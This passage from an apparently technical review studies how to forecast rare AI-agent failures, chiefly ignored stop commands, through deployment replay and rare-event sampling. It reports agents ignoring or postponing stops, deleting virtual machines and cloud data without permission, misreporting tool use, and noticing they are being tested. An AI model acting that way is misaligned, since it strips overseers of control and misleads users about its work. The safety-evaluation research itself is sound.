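4. Fix the grading instructions for each kind of misbehaviour, then measure how often it occurs in the replies. This rate is the forecast.
5. After release, grade a sample of the new model's real replies in the same way and compare the rates.

Language models do the grading, and they make mistakes. Using the same grader before and after release makes the comparison fairer. A grader that misses half the violations in the replay will probably miss about half in real use too, so the forecast can match the later measurement even though both are too low.

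The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases (GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4) between August 2025 and March 2026. The team forecast the rates of 20 kinds of misbehaviour for GPT-5.4, from hateful content to lying about the results of a web search. It finalised these forecasts after the model's release but before looking at the actual rates. The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective.

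### How accurate the forecasts were

OpenAI's usual tests reuse difficult prompts that made earlier models misbehave. Williams and colleagues compared these tests with replay on how well they predicted whether each of nine kinds of disallowed content would become more or less common with the next release. In 13 cases the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Replay correctly predicted the direction of 12 of these changes (92%), while the difficult prompts predicted 7 (54%). Only four of the 13 changes came from GPT-5.4, the one release with blind forecasts, but replay predicted the direction of all four correctly.

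Replay also forecasts the rates themselves. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.91 between forecast and real rates, on a logarithmic scale, over 60 pairs of category and release. The median forecast was wrong by a factor of 1.5. The table shows some of the best and worst forecasts for GPT-5.4, per 100,000 replies.

| Behaviour | Real rate, GPT-5.2 | Forecast, GPT-5.4 | Real rate, GPT-5.4 |
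|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The correlation is weaker evidence for replay than it seems, because GPT-5.4's real rates ranged from about 2 to 320 per 100,000, and any forecast that roughly separates common behaviours from rare ones will have a high correlation. For GPT-5.4 alone, the published rates give a correlation of about 0.88 for replay and 0.87 for assuming that GPT-5.2's rates would continue.

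Williams and colleagues predicted that replay would beat this simple assumption, but the data didn't support the prediction. Replay scored better in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse (p = 0.66). It did better in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only 3 of the other 9. Developers most need to know about large changes, but they can't be sure beforehand which rates will change.

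The worst forecast was for calculator hacking, in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. The forecast was 21 times too low and suggested that the behaviour had nearly disappeared, when it had become three times as common. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that errors of this size limit how far anyone can rely on the method in its current form.

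### Changed traffic and unfaithful replay

A forecast can be wrong because people use the new model differently, so the old prefixes no longer represent its traffic. It can also be wrong because the replay environment differs from the live service. To separate these errors, Williams and colleagues waited until GPT-5.4 was in use, then replayed its own conversations with the same model. This allowed two comparisons:

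- **Environment error:** They compared GPT-5.4's rates when replaying its own conversations with its real rates. The traffic and the model are the same, so any systematic gap comes from the environment.
- **Prefix error:** They compared GPT-5.4's rates when replaying GPT-5.2's conversations with its rates when replaying its own. The environment and the model are the same, so any systematic gap comes from the change in traffic.

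The environment caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect environment, the worst forecast would have been wrong by a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause was that they generated the replies with different software from the live service, a problem they have since fixed.

Later results suggest the environment has improved. In OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the median environment error was a factor of 1.2 for disallowed content and 1.5 for misaligned behaviour such as deception. However, OpenAI had changed its replay system so much that it couldn't fairly check its earlier forecasts for GPT-5.5 against that model's real rates.

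These results are mildly reassuring about traffic shift, since changes in the mix of conversations between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 distorted the forecasts by a factor of 2.5 at most. We shouldn't expect the same limit to hold for stop commands. If emergency stops rose from 1 to 2 in 100,000 sessions, the overall rate of ignored stops, πf, would double, while the rates of hate or fabricated facts would barely move. The study compared successive versions of one product a few months apart, and Williams and colleagues warn that it isn't evidence about sudden changes in what a model can do, such as new tools.

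A replay environment that doesn't match the real one may also be harder to correct than a change in the event rate. A change in the event rate only requires updating π, but if the replay leaves out the control that ends a run, the agent is in a different situation when the command arrives, and f itself may be wrong.

### Replaying the work of agents

Agents are harder to replay than chatbots because a single task can involve hundreds of tool calls that read or change files, databases and websites. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the harm the developer is trying to forecast.

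Williams and colleagues used a second language model to simulate the results of tool calls. They tested the simulator on about 120,000 recorded tasks that OpenAI staff had given to Codex, the company's coding agent. The simulator could consult the original recording, a copy of the code from that time, a database of past tool results and read-only network services. To measure realism, they gave another model one real and one simulated continuation of the same task and asked it to pick the real one. It mistakenly picked the simulated one 11.6% of the time when the simulator had none of these aids. When the simulator had all of them, the error rate was 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

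OpenAI now uses this method to compare models before release. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a test in which GPT-6 Astra and the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol continued the same 54,218 internal Codex tasks. An automated monitor flagged serious misbehaviour, such as deleting cloud data without asking, in 34 of Astra's continuations and 73 of Sol's. When two replays are compared, some errors in the environment should affect both models and partly cancel out.

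### Whether replays look like tests

Replayed conversations look much less like tests than traditional evaluations do. Williams and colleagues collected GPT-5.2's responses in real use, in replays of its own conversations and in several traditional evaluations. They measured evaluation awareness in three ways. In separate calls, GPT-5.2 classified each transcript as real use or a test. Monitors searched the model's written reasoning for statements that it was in an alignment test, and for "metagaming", which here means any reasoning about how people might grade or oversee it.

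| Source | Classified as a test | Reasoning mentions an alignment test | Metagaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real use | 5.4% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Replayed conversations | 5.1% | 0.007% | 0.08% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.8% | 61.9% |
| SWE-bench | 100% | 0% | 29.1% |

In each group of traditional evaluations, the judge classified 98.9% to 100% of transcripts as tests, often because of obvious clues such as exam-style questions. Many of the real conversations it misclassified as tests involved users trying out the model or asking for help with school assignments.

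This was an easy case for replay, because GPT-5.2 was continuing its own conversations. When a developer tests a new model, the earlier replies in the conversation come from an older one, and the new model might detect that their style differs from its own.

The later results for agents are less reassuring. In the Codex replay, GPT-6 Astra's reasoning showed evaluation awareness in 9.6% of tasks, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.76% in the original traffic. OpenAI cautions that the original traffic's rate isn't directly comparable because several models produced that traffic. When OpenAI excluded tasks in which either model showed awareness, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol. Awareness that the models didn't express in their reasoning could still have affected both models' results.

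### Replaying public conversations

Outside researchers can't see OpenAI's logs, so Williams and colleagues also tried the method on 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public dataset. The conversations date from 2023 and 2024, but the forecasts were still informative. They were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts based on recent private data. When used to predict which of two models would misbehave less, they were right 63.9% of the time.

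Sheahan and Carroll (2026) extended the analysis to five OpenAI models in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*. The forecasts had a correlation of 0.65 with the real rates, and 95% were within a factor of about 11 of them. For the six categories closely related to agents' work, such as promising to continue a task in the background, the average error was about 37 times as large as for the rest. About two-thirds of the conversations had no more than two user messages, so they were very different from modern agent sessions.

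WildChat is therefore a poor source of stop commands for agents. SWE-chat would be better because it contains long coding sessions with real interruptions. However, its users chose to publish their work, and nobody has checked forecasts from it against a company's private rates. In one respect, stops would be easier for outsiders to study than deception, because graders can usually tell from an agent's actions whether it stopped but often need a model's private reasoning to detect deception.

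### Common corrections and rare stops

Uniform replay should work well for common oversight events. In SWE-chat, users interrupted Claude Code in 4.5% of turns. If OpenAI's staff interrupt Codex about as often, a replay of 50,000 turns would include about 2,250 that follow an interruption. Each of these prefixes would end with the user's next message after the interruption, and the grader would check whether the agent resumed the work the user had halted. A failure rate f of 1.4% would produce about 32 failures, enough for a rough forecast.

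Emergency stops are far too rare for replayed conversations to show how often they would be ignored. At the invented service's rate of one stop in 2 million turns, a replay of a million turns would contain 0.5 stops on average, and about 61% of such replays would contain none. With an f of 1.4%, ignored stops would occur about once in 143 million turns. OpenAI says its experiments can't be expected to measure anything rarer than 1 in 200,000 messages, a rate about 700 times higher. Williams and colleagues warn that a million-conversation replay would probably miss a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations.

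Some stops would be missing however many turns the developer replayed. Each prefix ends with a user message, so the method misses halt signals that arrive in a tool's output partway through a turn, as well as cases where the user closes the program without typing anything. The main ChatGPT study also excluded Codex, business accounts and API traffic, where most emergency stops of agents probably occur.

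### Stops provoked by the old model

People often stop an agent because of something it has just done, so an old model's logs contain the stops that model provoked. In one incident in the GPT-5.6 system card, a user authorised GPT-5.6 Sol to delete three virtual machines. It couldn't find them, so it chose three others without asking, killed their active processes and force-removed working files. It stopped after the user objected.

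A developer could replay this conversation up to the objection to see whether a newer model would stop too. But the newer model might never have touched the wrong machines, in which case the user would have had no reason to object. It might also make mistakes that Sol never made, and the logs don't contain the commands users would give to stop them.

This can make f and πf wrong in opposite directions. In the earlier example, a new version that made fewer minor mistakes had fewer failures a day (2.3 instead of 2.9) but a higher f (5.75% instead of 2.9%). Even a perfectly faithful replay of the old version's stops would forecast the old figures for both, so its forecast of daily failures would be too high and its forecast of f would be about half the true value.

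Taking prefixes from early use of the new model is a partial solution. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) describes replays of internal coding work that drew on conversations from both the previous model and a pre-final version of the new one. Some of the stops in those logs would be responses to the new model's own behavior. But a short internal trial may contain no emergency stops, and a company's own engineers may stop an agent for different reasons than its customers do.

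### Oversampling conversations with stop commands

For rare failures, Williams and colleagues suggest choosing more of the conversations in which misbehaviour is likely, then correcting for the bias. For stop commands, the developer would search its logs for conversations that contain one, replay all of those, and replay only a small sample of the rest. The overall failure rate is then:

πf = W₁r₁ + W₂r₂

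Here W₁ is the fraction of all traffic that belongs to the group found by the search, and r₁ is the rate of ignored stops when the new model replays that group. W₂ and r₂ are the same quantities for the remaining traffic. This is the importance weighting described earlier, applied to groups of conversations.

Suppose the invented service keeps a month of logs, with 300 million sessions and 3,000 emergency stops. A search finds 2,850 of the stops, and reviewers confirm that they are genuine. The new model replays each one and ignores 40, or 1.4%. Only one turn in 2 million contains a stop, so a uniform sample would need about 5.7 billion replays to include 2,850 stops.

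If the model would obey all 150 stops that the search missed, f is 1.3%, but if it would ignore them all, f is 6.3%. The missed stops may well be unusual ones, such as sarcastic remarks or orders in a language that the search handles badly, and an agent could easily misread those too.

Replaying a sample of the remaining sessions wouldn't settle the question. A sample of 100,000 would have only a 5% chance of containing a missed stop, and each session in it would represent about 3,000 others. If the sample did contain one and the model ignored it, the estimated number of failures in the month would jump from 40 to about 3,040. A broader search, with people checking the results, would be a better use of the effort.

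Oversampling's main advantage over inserting stop commands at random is that it keeps the moments when people really wanted the agent to stop. It also keeps the commands' original wording and context, which should make the replay look less like a test.

The developer would need several things to do this well:

- **Enough logs:** Oversampling reduces the number of replays but not the number of sessions that the developer has to search. Putting f below 0.1% still takes about 3,000 independent stops without a failure.
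- **Evidence of authority:** Reviewers have to know whether the person giving the command was entitled to give it. OpenAI removes identifying information before replaying conversations, which could remove that evidence for both the reviewers and the model.
- **A faithful copy of the situation:** The replay has to recreate the agent's files, running processes and stop controls at the moment of the command. OpenAI's Codex replay for Astra used only tasks whose workspace it could recover. Emergencies may often be the tasks where it can't, for example because the agent has just deleted the workspace.

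### Published forecasts for stop commands

No one seems to have published a forecast of how often a deployed model will fail to comply with stop commands. None of the 20 categories in the GPT-5.4 study covers such failures. OpenAI's later replays come closer, because their monitors look for agents that ignore instructions or exceed the limits a user has set. An ignored stop command could count as either, but the published results don't count such cases separately.

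OpenAI has also tested whether its always-on agents, called dots, adapt when someone changes their permissions or the scope of a task partway through. The agents passed 45 of 49 trials in this inserted-event test, including all 17 with an explicit change in permission. However, 17 independent trials without a failure only put the failure rate below about 16%. OpenAI also didn't combine the result with an estimate of how often users withdraw permission, which it would need to forecast failures in real use.

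## Estimating probabilities too low to observe directly

A few thousand inserted stop commands can show that an agent's failure rate per command, f, is below about 0.1%, but it would take about 3 million to show that f is below one in a million. Several recent methods estimate probabilities this small from far fewer samples. Some make failures more common in a controlled way, and one extrapolates from the contexts where failure is most likely. Researchers have tested them mainly on small models and artificial events.

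### Rare inputs and rare outputs

An agent can have a very low f for two reasons. As before, f is the average of r(x), the agent's probability of disobeying in context x, over the contexts in which people give stop commands. The agent's failures might be rare outputs, meaning that it has a tiny chance of disobeying in every context because language models usually choose each token (a word or part of a word) partly at random. Or they might come from rare inputs, meaning that it disobeys every time but only in a few unusual contexts, such as when a command in Welsh arrives during a backup.

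Suppose both agents have an f of 1 in 100,000. If an evaluator sampled a million replies in one ordinary context, the first agent would fail about 10 times and the second would never fail. If the evaluator instead sampled one reply in each of a million different contexts, both agents would fail about 10 times, and the evaluator couldn't tell them apart.

| Method | Kind of rarity | What the evaluator varies |
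|---|---|---|
| Importance sampling over replies | Rare output | The reply, in one fixed context |
| Splitting during a reply | Rare output | The reply, in one fixed context |
| Splitting over a model's internal states | Rare input | The input, for a model that always picks its most probable token |
| Extrapolation from the worst contexts | Mainly rare input | The context, with a failure probability measured for each |

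### Importance sampling over replies

Importance sampling replaces the agent with an altered version that fails much more often, then corrects for the change. The evaluator samples N replies from the altered model, gives each one a weight and averages the weights of the failures:

estimate of r(x) = (1/N) × Σ F(yᵢ) p(yᵢ) / q(yᵢ)

Here yᵢ is the i-th reply, and F is 1 if that reply is a failure and 0 otherwise. The real agent gives the reply with probability p, and the altered model gives it with probability q. Reweighting a replay of oversampled conversations works the same way, except that its weights come from traffic shares instead of from p and q.

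In this invented example, the real agent disobeys a certain stop command once in 10,000 replies:

| Reply | Probability, real agent | Probability, altered model | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stops | 99.99% | 50% | 2.0 |
| Postpones the stop | 0.008% | 40% | 0.0002 |
| Carries on with the task | 0.002% | 10% | 0.0002 |

In 1,000 samples from the altered model, we would expect 400 postponements and 100 replies that carry on. Their weights add up to 0.1, and dividing by 1,000 gives 0.0001, the correct failure rate. This estimate is typically off by about 3%. Direct sampling would need about 10 million replies to be as precise.

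Scoring has to be almost perfect because a compliant reply has a weight of 2. Mistaking one compliant reply for a failure would add 0.002 to the estimate, making it about 21 times too high.

Long replies are also a problem, because a reply's weight is the product of its tokens' ratios. If the altered model made every token about 9% less likely than the real agent does, each ratio would be 1.1, and the weight would be about 117 for a 50-token reply and about 5 × 10²⁰ for a 500-token reply.

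### When the altered model misses a route to failure

The altered model in the example works well because it multiplies the probability of both kinds of failure by the same factor. Suppose instead that it postpones in 50% of replies but carries on with the task in only one in a million. Then the weight is 0.00016 for a postponement and 20 for carrying on.

About 99.9% of tests with 1,000 samples would contain no replies of the second kind. These tests would give an estimated failure rate of about 0.00008, which is 20% too low, and their results would look very consistent. In the other 0.1%, a single reply with a weight of 20 would make the estimate about 200 times too high. The average over all tests would still be correct, but an evaluator who runs one test would almost certainly underestimate the failure rate.

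The underestimate is only 20% because the missed route accounts for a fifth of failures. If the altered model had amplified only the rarer route, the usual estimate would be a fifth of the true rate. If the altered model could never produce one of the routes, even the average estimate would be wrong.

Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, separate the two sources of error. If the altered model fails in a share h of its replies, the variance of the estimate, divided by the square of the true probability, is:

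(1/N) × [(1 − h)/h + χ²/h]

The first term is large when the altered model rarely fails. The second depends on χ², which is zero if the altered model makes every route to failure more likely by the same factor, and grows as it raises some routes less than others. In the bad example, the altered model fails half the time, but χ² is about 20,000 and the total is about 40,000/N. This is four times worse than sampling directly from the unaltered model, which gives 10,000/N.

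The samples can't reliably reveal this problem, because the neglected failures don't appear in them. Yang and colleagues use the spread of the observed weights to guide training, but they warn that this spread can look fine even when the true variance is enormous.

### Iterative Unalignment

Iterative Unalignment, Yang and colleagues' method, produces the altered model by training a copy of the original. Training raises a surrogate score that should increase as the rare event becomes more likely. A penalty discourages large departures from the original, and the method strengthens this penalty when the observed weights become too uneven.

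The surrogate can be imprecise, but it should cover every important route to the event. Suppose the event is an agent gaining elevated permissions and then deleting data. A surrogate that rewards any deletion command would waste some samples on deletions that fail for lack of permission. A surrogate that rewards only one of several deletion commands would be worse, because the penalty can't restore routes that the surrogate leaves out.

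Yang and colleagues tested the method on 319 events with two models, GPT-2 Small (about 120 million parameters) and Gemma-2 (about 2.6 billion). Most tests estimated the probability that a particular token would appear somewhere in a continuation of 10, 30 or 50 tokens. The team could calculate the probabilities of these events accurately, down to about one in a billion, and check the estimates against these values, though the events aren't really failures.

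In tests on GPT-2 Small with 50-token continuations, Iterative Unalignment needed about 1,100 samples on average to get 95% of estimates within a factor of ten of the truth for events with probabilities between 1 in 100 million and 1 in 10 million. Direct sampling needed about 92 million. Training the altered model takes a lot of computation, so the reduction in total computation was smaller, about 950-fold. The reduction stayed above 800-fold at all three continuation lengths and every accuracy level plotted.

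The savings were much smaller for events that required several tokens. When three words had to appear in a given order, the results depended heavily on the event's rarity:

| Probability of the event | Samples, direct sampling | Samples, Iterative Unalignment | Saving in total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 390 | 1,156 | 96 | 0.017-fold |
| 1 in 9,700 | 28,999 | 256 | 0.42-fold |
| 1 in 33,000 | 99,215 | 256 | 1.4-fold |
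| 1 in 800,000 | 2,402,465 | 1,152 | 35-fold |

For the most common of these events, the method took about 60 times as much computation as direct sampling, because of the training. When the three words could appear in any order, it reduced computation by at most a factor of 11, probably because the altered model had to cover more ways of producing them. Estimates for single tokens of similar rarity also took about four times as many samples on Gemma-2 as on GPT-2 Small. The 800-fold figure is therefore a poor guide to how much computation the method would save on a large model with a complicated kind of failure.

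These tests also gave the method an unusually good surrogate, the probability of the target token itself. Yang and colleagues cite work by Angell and colleagues on harmful replies, which is closer to a real safety problem. Angell and colleagues estimated probabilities near 1 in 10,000 by changing a model's internal activations, with 10 to 20 times fewer samples than direct sampling. However, their method needs examples of the harmful behaviour, and these may be hard to find for an agent that almost always stops when told to.

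Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, sample unusual texts without training an altered model. They start with a complete text, cut it at some point and let the original model write a new ending. They then accept or reject the new version according to a rule that favours unusual texts. They repeat this while varying how strongly the rule favours them, then combine the samples, weighting each to undo the bias. Their test model, TinyStories-8M, writes children's stories, and one of their rare events was a story that is very hard to read.

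Yang and colleagues tried this approach on their token events. It was accurate for moderately rare events but found no examples of events rarer than about 1 in 100,000, even with 38% more computing than their own method. They suggest that small changes to a text rarely lead to an isolated kind of failure. For the same reason, a search that starts from compliant replies could miss an unusual form of disobedience.

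### Splitting a rare reply into likelier steps

Splitting methods break a rare event into a chain of more common ones. Suppose an agent questions a stop command in 1 of every 100 replies, decides to keep working in 1 of every 100 of those, and then issues a task command in 1 of every 10 of those. Multiplying these rates shows that it disobeys in 1 of every 100,000 replies.

An evaluator could start 1,000 replies and find about 10 in which the model questions the command. They would copy these to get back to 1,000, let the model continue each copy, and find about 10 in which it decides to keep working. After another round of copying, the model would issue a task command in about 100 of the 1,000 continuations. Multiplying the three shares gives an estimated probability of 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.1, or 1 in 100,000, from only 3,000 partial replies.

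The typical error would be about 45% at best, because each of the first two shares depends on only about 10 replies. Direct sampling would still need about 480,000 replies to get an error that small. But the copies share the same beginnings, so they aren't independent, like the repeated trials within one session in ShutdownMod. If the 10 replies that questioned the command all did so for the same reason, the evaluator would learn little about what happens after other reasons.

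Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, adapt a splitting method from molecular simulation:

1. Start N replies to the same prompt, each with a weight of 1/N.
2. Let the original model write the next few tokens of each one.
3. Group the partial replies by how likely they seem to lead to the rare event.
4. Copy replies in small groups and drop some from large ones, so that each group has about the same number. Divide each group's total weight equally among its members.
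5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the replies are complete, then add up the weights of those in which the event occurred.

Suppose that 2 of 100 partial replies look likely to disobey. After step 4, these 2 would have become 50 copies with a total weight of 0.02, or 0.0004 each. If 5 of the copies eventually disobeyed and no other reply did, the estimate would be 0.002.

The estimates are correct on average no matter how the evaluator groups the replies, but poor grouping makes individual estimates less precise. Liu, Didier and colleagues first group replies by the model's internal representations, which may indicate where a reply is heading before the text does, and later by the score that defines the event.

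Their efficiency gains were modest. In one test, a small story-writing model produced a toxic story about once in 81,000 attempts, and each estimate used 14,336 samples. The best grouping was about 2.2 times as efficient as direct sampling, but grouping by the event score alone was only 0.38 times as efficient, and random grouping 0.18 times. Two other methods, which sample from altered distributions, gave more variable estimates than direct sampling would have.

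The method was also tested on Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with prompts that ask for harmful content. For Llama, the published probabilities range from about 0.25% to 4%, high enough to measure by direct sampling. On the disinformation prompt, 2.9% of the method's samples were harmful, barely more than the 2.6% from direct sampling. These tests show that the method runs on larger models, but not that it can measure very rare failures in them.

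An evaluator using Weighted Ensemble can reuse the samples after widening the definition of failure, because all the replies come from the original model. In a test on toxic stories, Liu, Didier and colleagues lowered the toxicity threshold after sampling. The two rival methods then underestimated the new probability by about 60%, while the best Weighted Ensemble versions were within about 2%. Reusing samples would be useful for stop commands, because an evaluator who first counted only open refusals to stop could later add postponements without collecting new replies.

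### Splitting over unusual inputs

Splitting can also be used when the inputs that cause an event are rare. In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) study models that always choose their most probable next token, so the same input always produces the same output. They estimate how often a randomly chosen input would make the model output a particular token.

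The method works on a model's activations, the internal numbers the model calculates from an input. It scores each set of activations by how close the target token is to being the model's top choice. At each level, the method raises the required score, discards the activations that fall short, copies the rest and changes the copies slightly. The estimated probability is the product of the shares that survive each level. If half survived each time, the estimate after 20 levels would be about one in a million.

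Activations are easier to change gradually than text, but some altered activations may not correspond to any possible text. The method also has to assume a distribution for the activations, which it fits to a sample of ordinary inputs. If that distribution has the wrong tails, the estimate is wrong even if the splitting works perfectly.

Parulekar and Liu tested the method on models with one, two and four layers, for tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and 1 in 100,000. The inputs were mostly unnatural because the benchmark chose each token independently, whereas stop commands in a real conversation are much more structured. The method also handles only one output token so far, not a whole reply or a series of actions.

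### Scoring estimates of very small probabilities

The choice of error score can determine which of these methods ranks best. Squared relative error is a common score, but it gives large underestimates only a small penalty. An estimate of zero gets a penalty of 1, while an estimate ten times too high gets 81. In one comparison by Yang and colleagues, the event with the worst estimates appeared to improve most over direct sampling, because most of its estimates were far too low.

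Yang and colleagues instead measure error as the number of factors of ten between an estimate and the true value, and report the 95th percentile of this error over repeated runs. An estimate ten times too high counts the same as one ten times too low, and an estimate of zero counts as an infinite error.

Parulekar and Liu propose a score that stays finite at zero and lets the evaluator decide how much worse an underestimate is. If q is the true probability and p the estimate, the penalty is:

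∫ from q to p of (t − q) / (t + ε)^α dt

The small constant ε keeps the penalty finite when p is zero. The penalties are also rescaled so that errors on common and rare events count about equally. The parameter α controls how heavily underestimates are penalized relative to overestimates. If ε is negligible and α is 1.5, an estimate ten times too low gets the same penalty as one ten times too high. If α is 2, the underestimate gets 4.8 times the penalty.

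This changed the ranking in their tests. With α at 1.5, their splitting method beat the strongest older method on the one-layer and four-layer models and roughly tied with it on the two-layer model. With α at 2, the older method did better because it tended to overestimate. For emergency stops, an underestimate is probably worse than an overestimate, but a method that always overestimates f could lead a developer to reject a safe agent.

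Any such score requires the true probabilities, so it can rank methods only on events already measured. Even the benchmark Parulekar and Liu used, with about 4.3 billion inputs for each distribution, would include only about four examples of a one-in-a-billion event.

### Extrapolating from the worst contexts

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, predict how bad the worst cases will be when a model receives many more queries than in testing. They first measure the probability that each test query produces the unwanted behaviour, which for stop commands would be r(x). The largest of these probabilities tends to grow with the number of queries, and they found that this growth is often regular.

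Let p be the failure probability that only 1 in n queries exceeds. The fitted relation is:

log(1/n) = aψ + b, where ψ = −log(−log p)

The method fits a straight line to the ten highest values of ψ in the test to estimate a and b, then extends the line to larger n. In effect, −log p shrinks by a constant factor each time n increases tenfold.

To illustrate, suppose that 1 in 100 contexts has a failure probability above 0.1%, and 1 in 1,000 has one above 1%. Using natural logarithms and just these two points, the forecasts are:

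| Number of contexts, n | −log p | Failure probability exceeded by 1 in n |
|---|---|---|
| 100 (measured) | 6.91 | 0.1% |
| 1,000 (measured) | 4.61 | 1% |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 3.07 | 4.6% |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 2.05 | 13% |

The forecast assumes that test queries and deployment queries come from the same distribution. It also assumes that the highest values follow a Gumbel-type tail, one of the three standard patterns for extreme values, and that the test is large enough for its ten highest values to show that pattern. Jones and colleagues argue that a Gumbel tail is plausible because of the way language models improve with training, but they justify it mainly by how well the forecasts work.

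The tests covered forecasts for up to 1,000 times as many queries as the evaluation used. One set of tests used automatically written queries designed to get Claude models to give specific instructions for making dangerous substances. Forecasts of the probability that the worst query would succeed were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. The average error was a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been very far off. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

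They also forecast the probability that at least one of n queries would produce the target output, which is closer to what a developer wants to know about ignored stops. With 1,000 test queries, these forecasts were off by a factor of about 20 on average. Such forecasts could help a developer see that some contexts are dangerous, but they are too rough to estimate f precisely.

### Applying these methods to stop commands

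None of these five papers measures how often an agent disobeys an actual stop command, or tests a long run with many tool calls. The closest test is a set of multiple-choice questions in Jones and colleagues, one of which asks whether the model would accept or resist a temporary shutdown for updates. They used about 100,000 system prompts to give Claude 3.5 Sonnet different roles and personalities, and measured the probability that it chose the bad answer.

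Across all 107 questions, which also covered power-seeking and models copying themselves elsewhere, the forecasts of the highest probability were off by an average of 5 percentage points. The average error was 14 points when no test prompt had made the bad answer more likely than the good one. Jones and colleagues caution that these answers may not match what a model does with more open-ended prompts. An answer about a hypothetical shutdown is even further from how an agent behaves when it is told to shut down halfway through a task.

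Still, some parts of these methods would suit a shutdown test well. In ShutdownMod, the agent registers a stop with an explicit command. For a model that replies immediately, an evaluator with access to its token probabilities could calculate the probability of that command without waiting for a failure. Yang and colleagues obtained their reference values similarly, by adding up the target token's probability at each step of ordinary runs.

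Most current agents reason before they act, so the evaluator would have to sample many pieces of reasoning and average the probability of stopping after each. This works if the chance of failure is spread evenly across them, but not if the agent fails only after a rare line of reasoning that the sample misses. Importance sampling or splitting would be more useful in that case.

Both would need a good signal that an agent is heading towards disobedience. Expressed doubt about the request is a candidate, since it was the most common reason for non-compliance on Terminal-Bench. But about half of the non-compliant replies on SWE-bench gave no reason. A surrogate based on doubt could miss all of those replies, and the estimate could be far too low.

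Importance sampling may still be practical for long runs, because an evaluator can replay a session up to the stop command and apply the method only to the reply, which leaves fewer token ratios to multiply. To catch an agent that stops and later resumes, the evaluator would need to follow it for longer. Splitting such a run would also require copying the agent's files and active processes at every checkpoint, which is feasible in a test environment but not on a live system.

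The computation required is a bigger problem. Yang and colleagues trained each altered model for a single event, using 38,400 sampled continuations for each token event. If an evaluator trained one for each of 3,000 contexts, training alone would take about 115 million samples. A single altered model might work for many contexts, but they didn't test this. Training an altered model also requires access to the original model's weights, so outsiders couldn't use the method on most of the leading models.

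Extrapolation needs fewer samples for each context but can't easily measure small probabilities. In one test with Claude 3.5 Haiku, Jones and colleagues sampled 100 replies to most queries, so the smallest nonzero failure rate they could observe for those queries was 1%. If an agent disobeyed 1 in 10,000 commands in every context, nearly all contexts would show zero failures at that sample size, leaving too little data to fit a line. Jones and colleagues suggest using importance sampling to measure the individual probabilities more efficiently. Using both methods would cover rare outputs and rare inputs, but would combine their errors.

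The new methods are unnecessary for many agents. Qwen disobeyed 6.1% of the stop commands in the SWE-chat sessions, a rate that a few hundred independent trials can measure reasonably well. The methods would be more useful for the four models that had no failures in those sessions. Even for those models, ordinary testing on more contexts is a better first step, since it could reveal failure rates well above the level at which the new methods save money.

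### The event rate and contexts nobody has sampled

None of these methods can estimate the event rate, π. Importance sampling works on replies because the evaluator can calculate the exact probability of any reply under both models. Nobody can calculate such probabilities for people's decisions to stop an agent. An evaluator could apply the methods to a language model that plays the user, but this would estimate how often the simulated user gives a stop command, not how often real people do.

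Extrapolation doesn't estimate π either, but π affects how far the forecast has to extend. The number of queries in the formula should be the number of stop commands, not the number of sessions. The invented service has 3.65 billion sessions a year but only 36,500 emergency stops. A forecast from 1,000 staged stops therefore has to extend by a factor of about 37, well within the range Jones and colleagues tested.

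However, the forecast covers only contexts like those in the test. Suppose an agent disobeys one in a million stops in nearly every context, but half of the stops in one context out of 100,000. Its average failure rate is about 6 in a million, and five-sixths of that comes from the bad context. A test with 1,000 contexts would miss the bad one 99% of the time. The tested contexts would then all have the same low probability of failure, so a line through the highest values would not predict the bad context's failure rate.

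Importance sampling and Weighted Ensemble sampling can't find the bad context because they keep the context fixed. The activation method could in principle reach internal states that no sampled input produced, but it estimates how common these states are from the sampled inputs.

Evaluators can search for bad contexts, for example by having another model write difficult ones. This is useful because a developer can fix a failure without knowing how common it is. But Jones and colleagues point out that such searches can find failures too rare to matter and miss others. A successful search shows that an agent can fail in a particular context, but it doesn't show how often people will give commands in that context.

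As in ordinary testing, leaving out contexts can easily cause a larger error than imprecision in the estimate. Suppose an evaluator correctly finds that an agent ignores one in a million stop commands in the contexts they sampled. At 100 commands a day, that is about one failure every 27 years. But if 1 in 1,000 real stop commands comes from a kind of context the sample left out, and the agent ignores half of those, it will fail about every 20 days.
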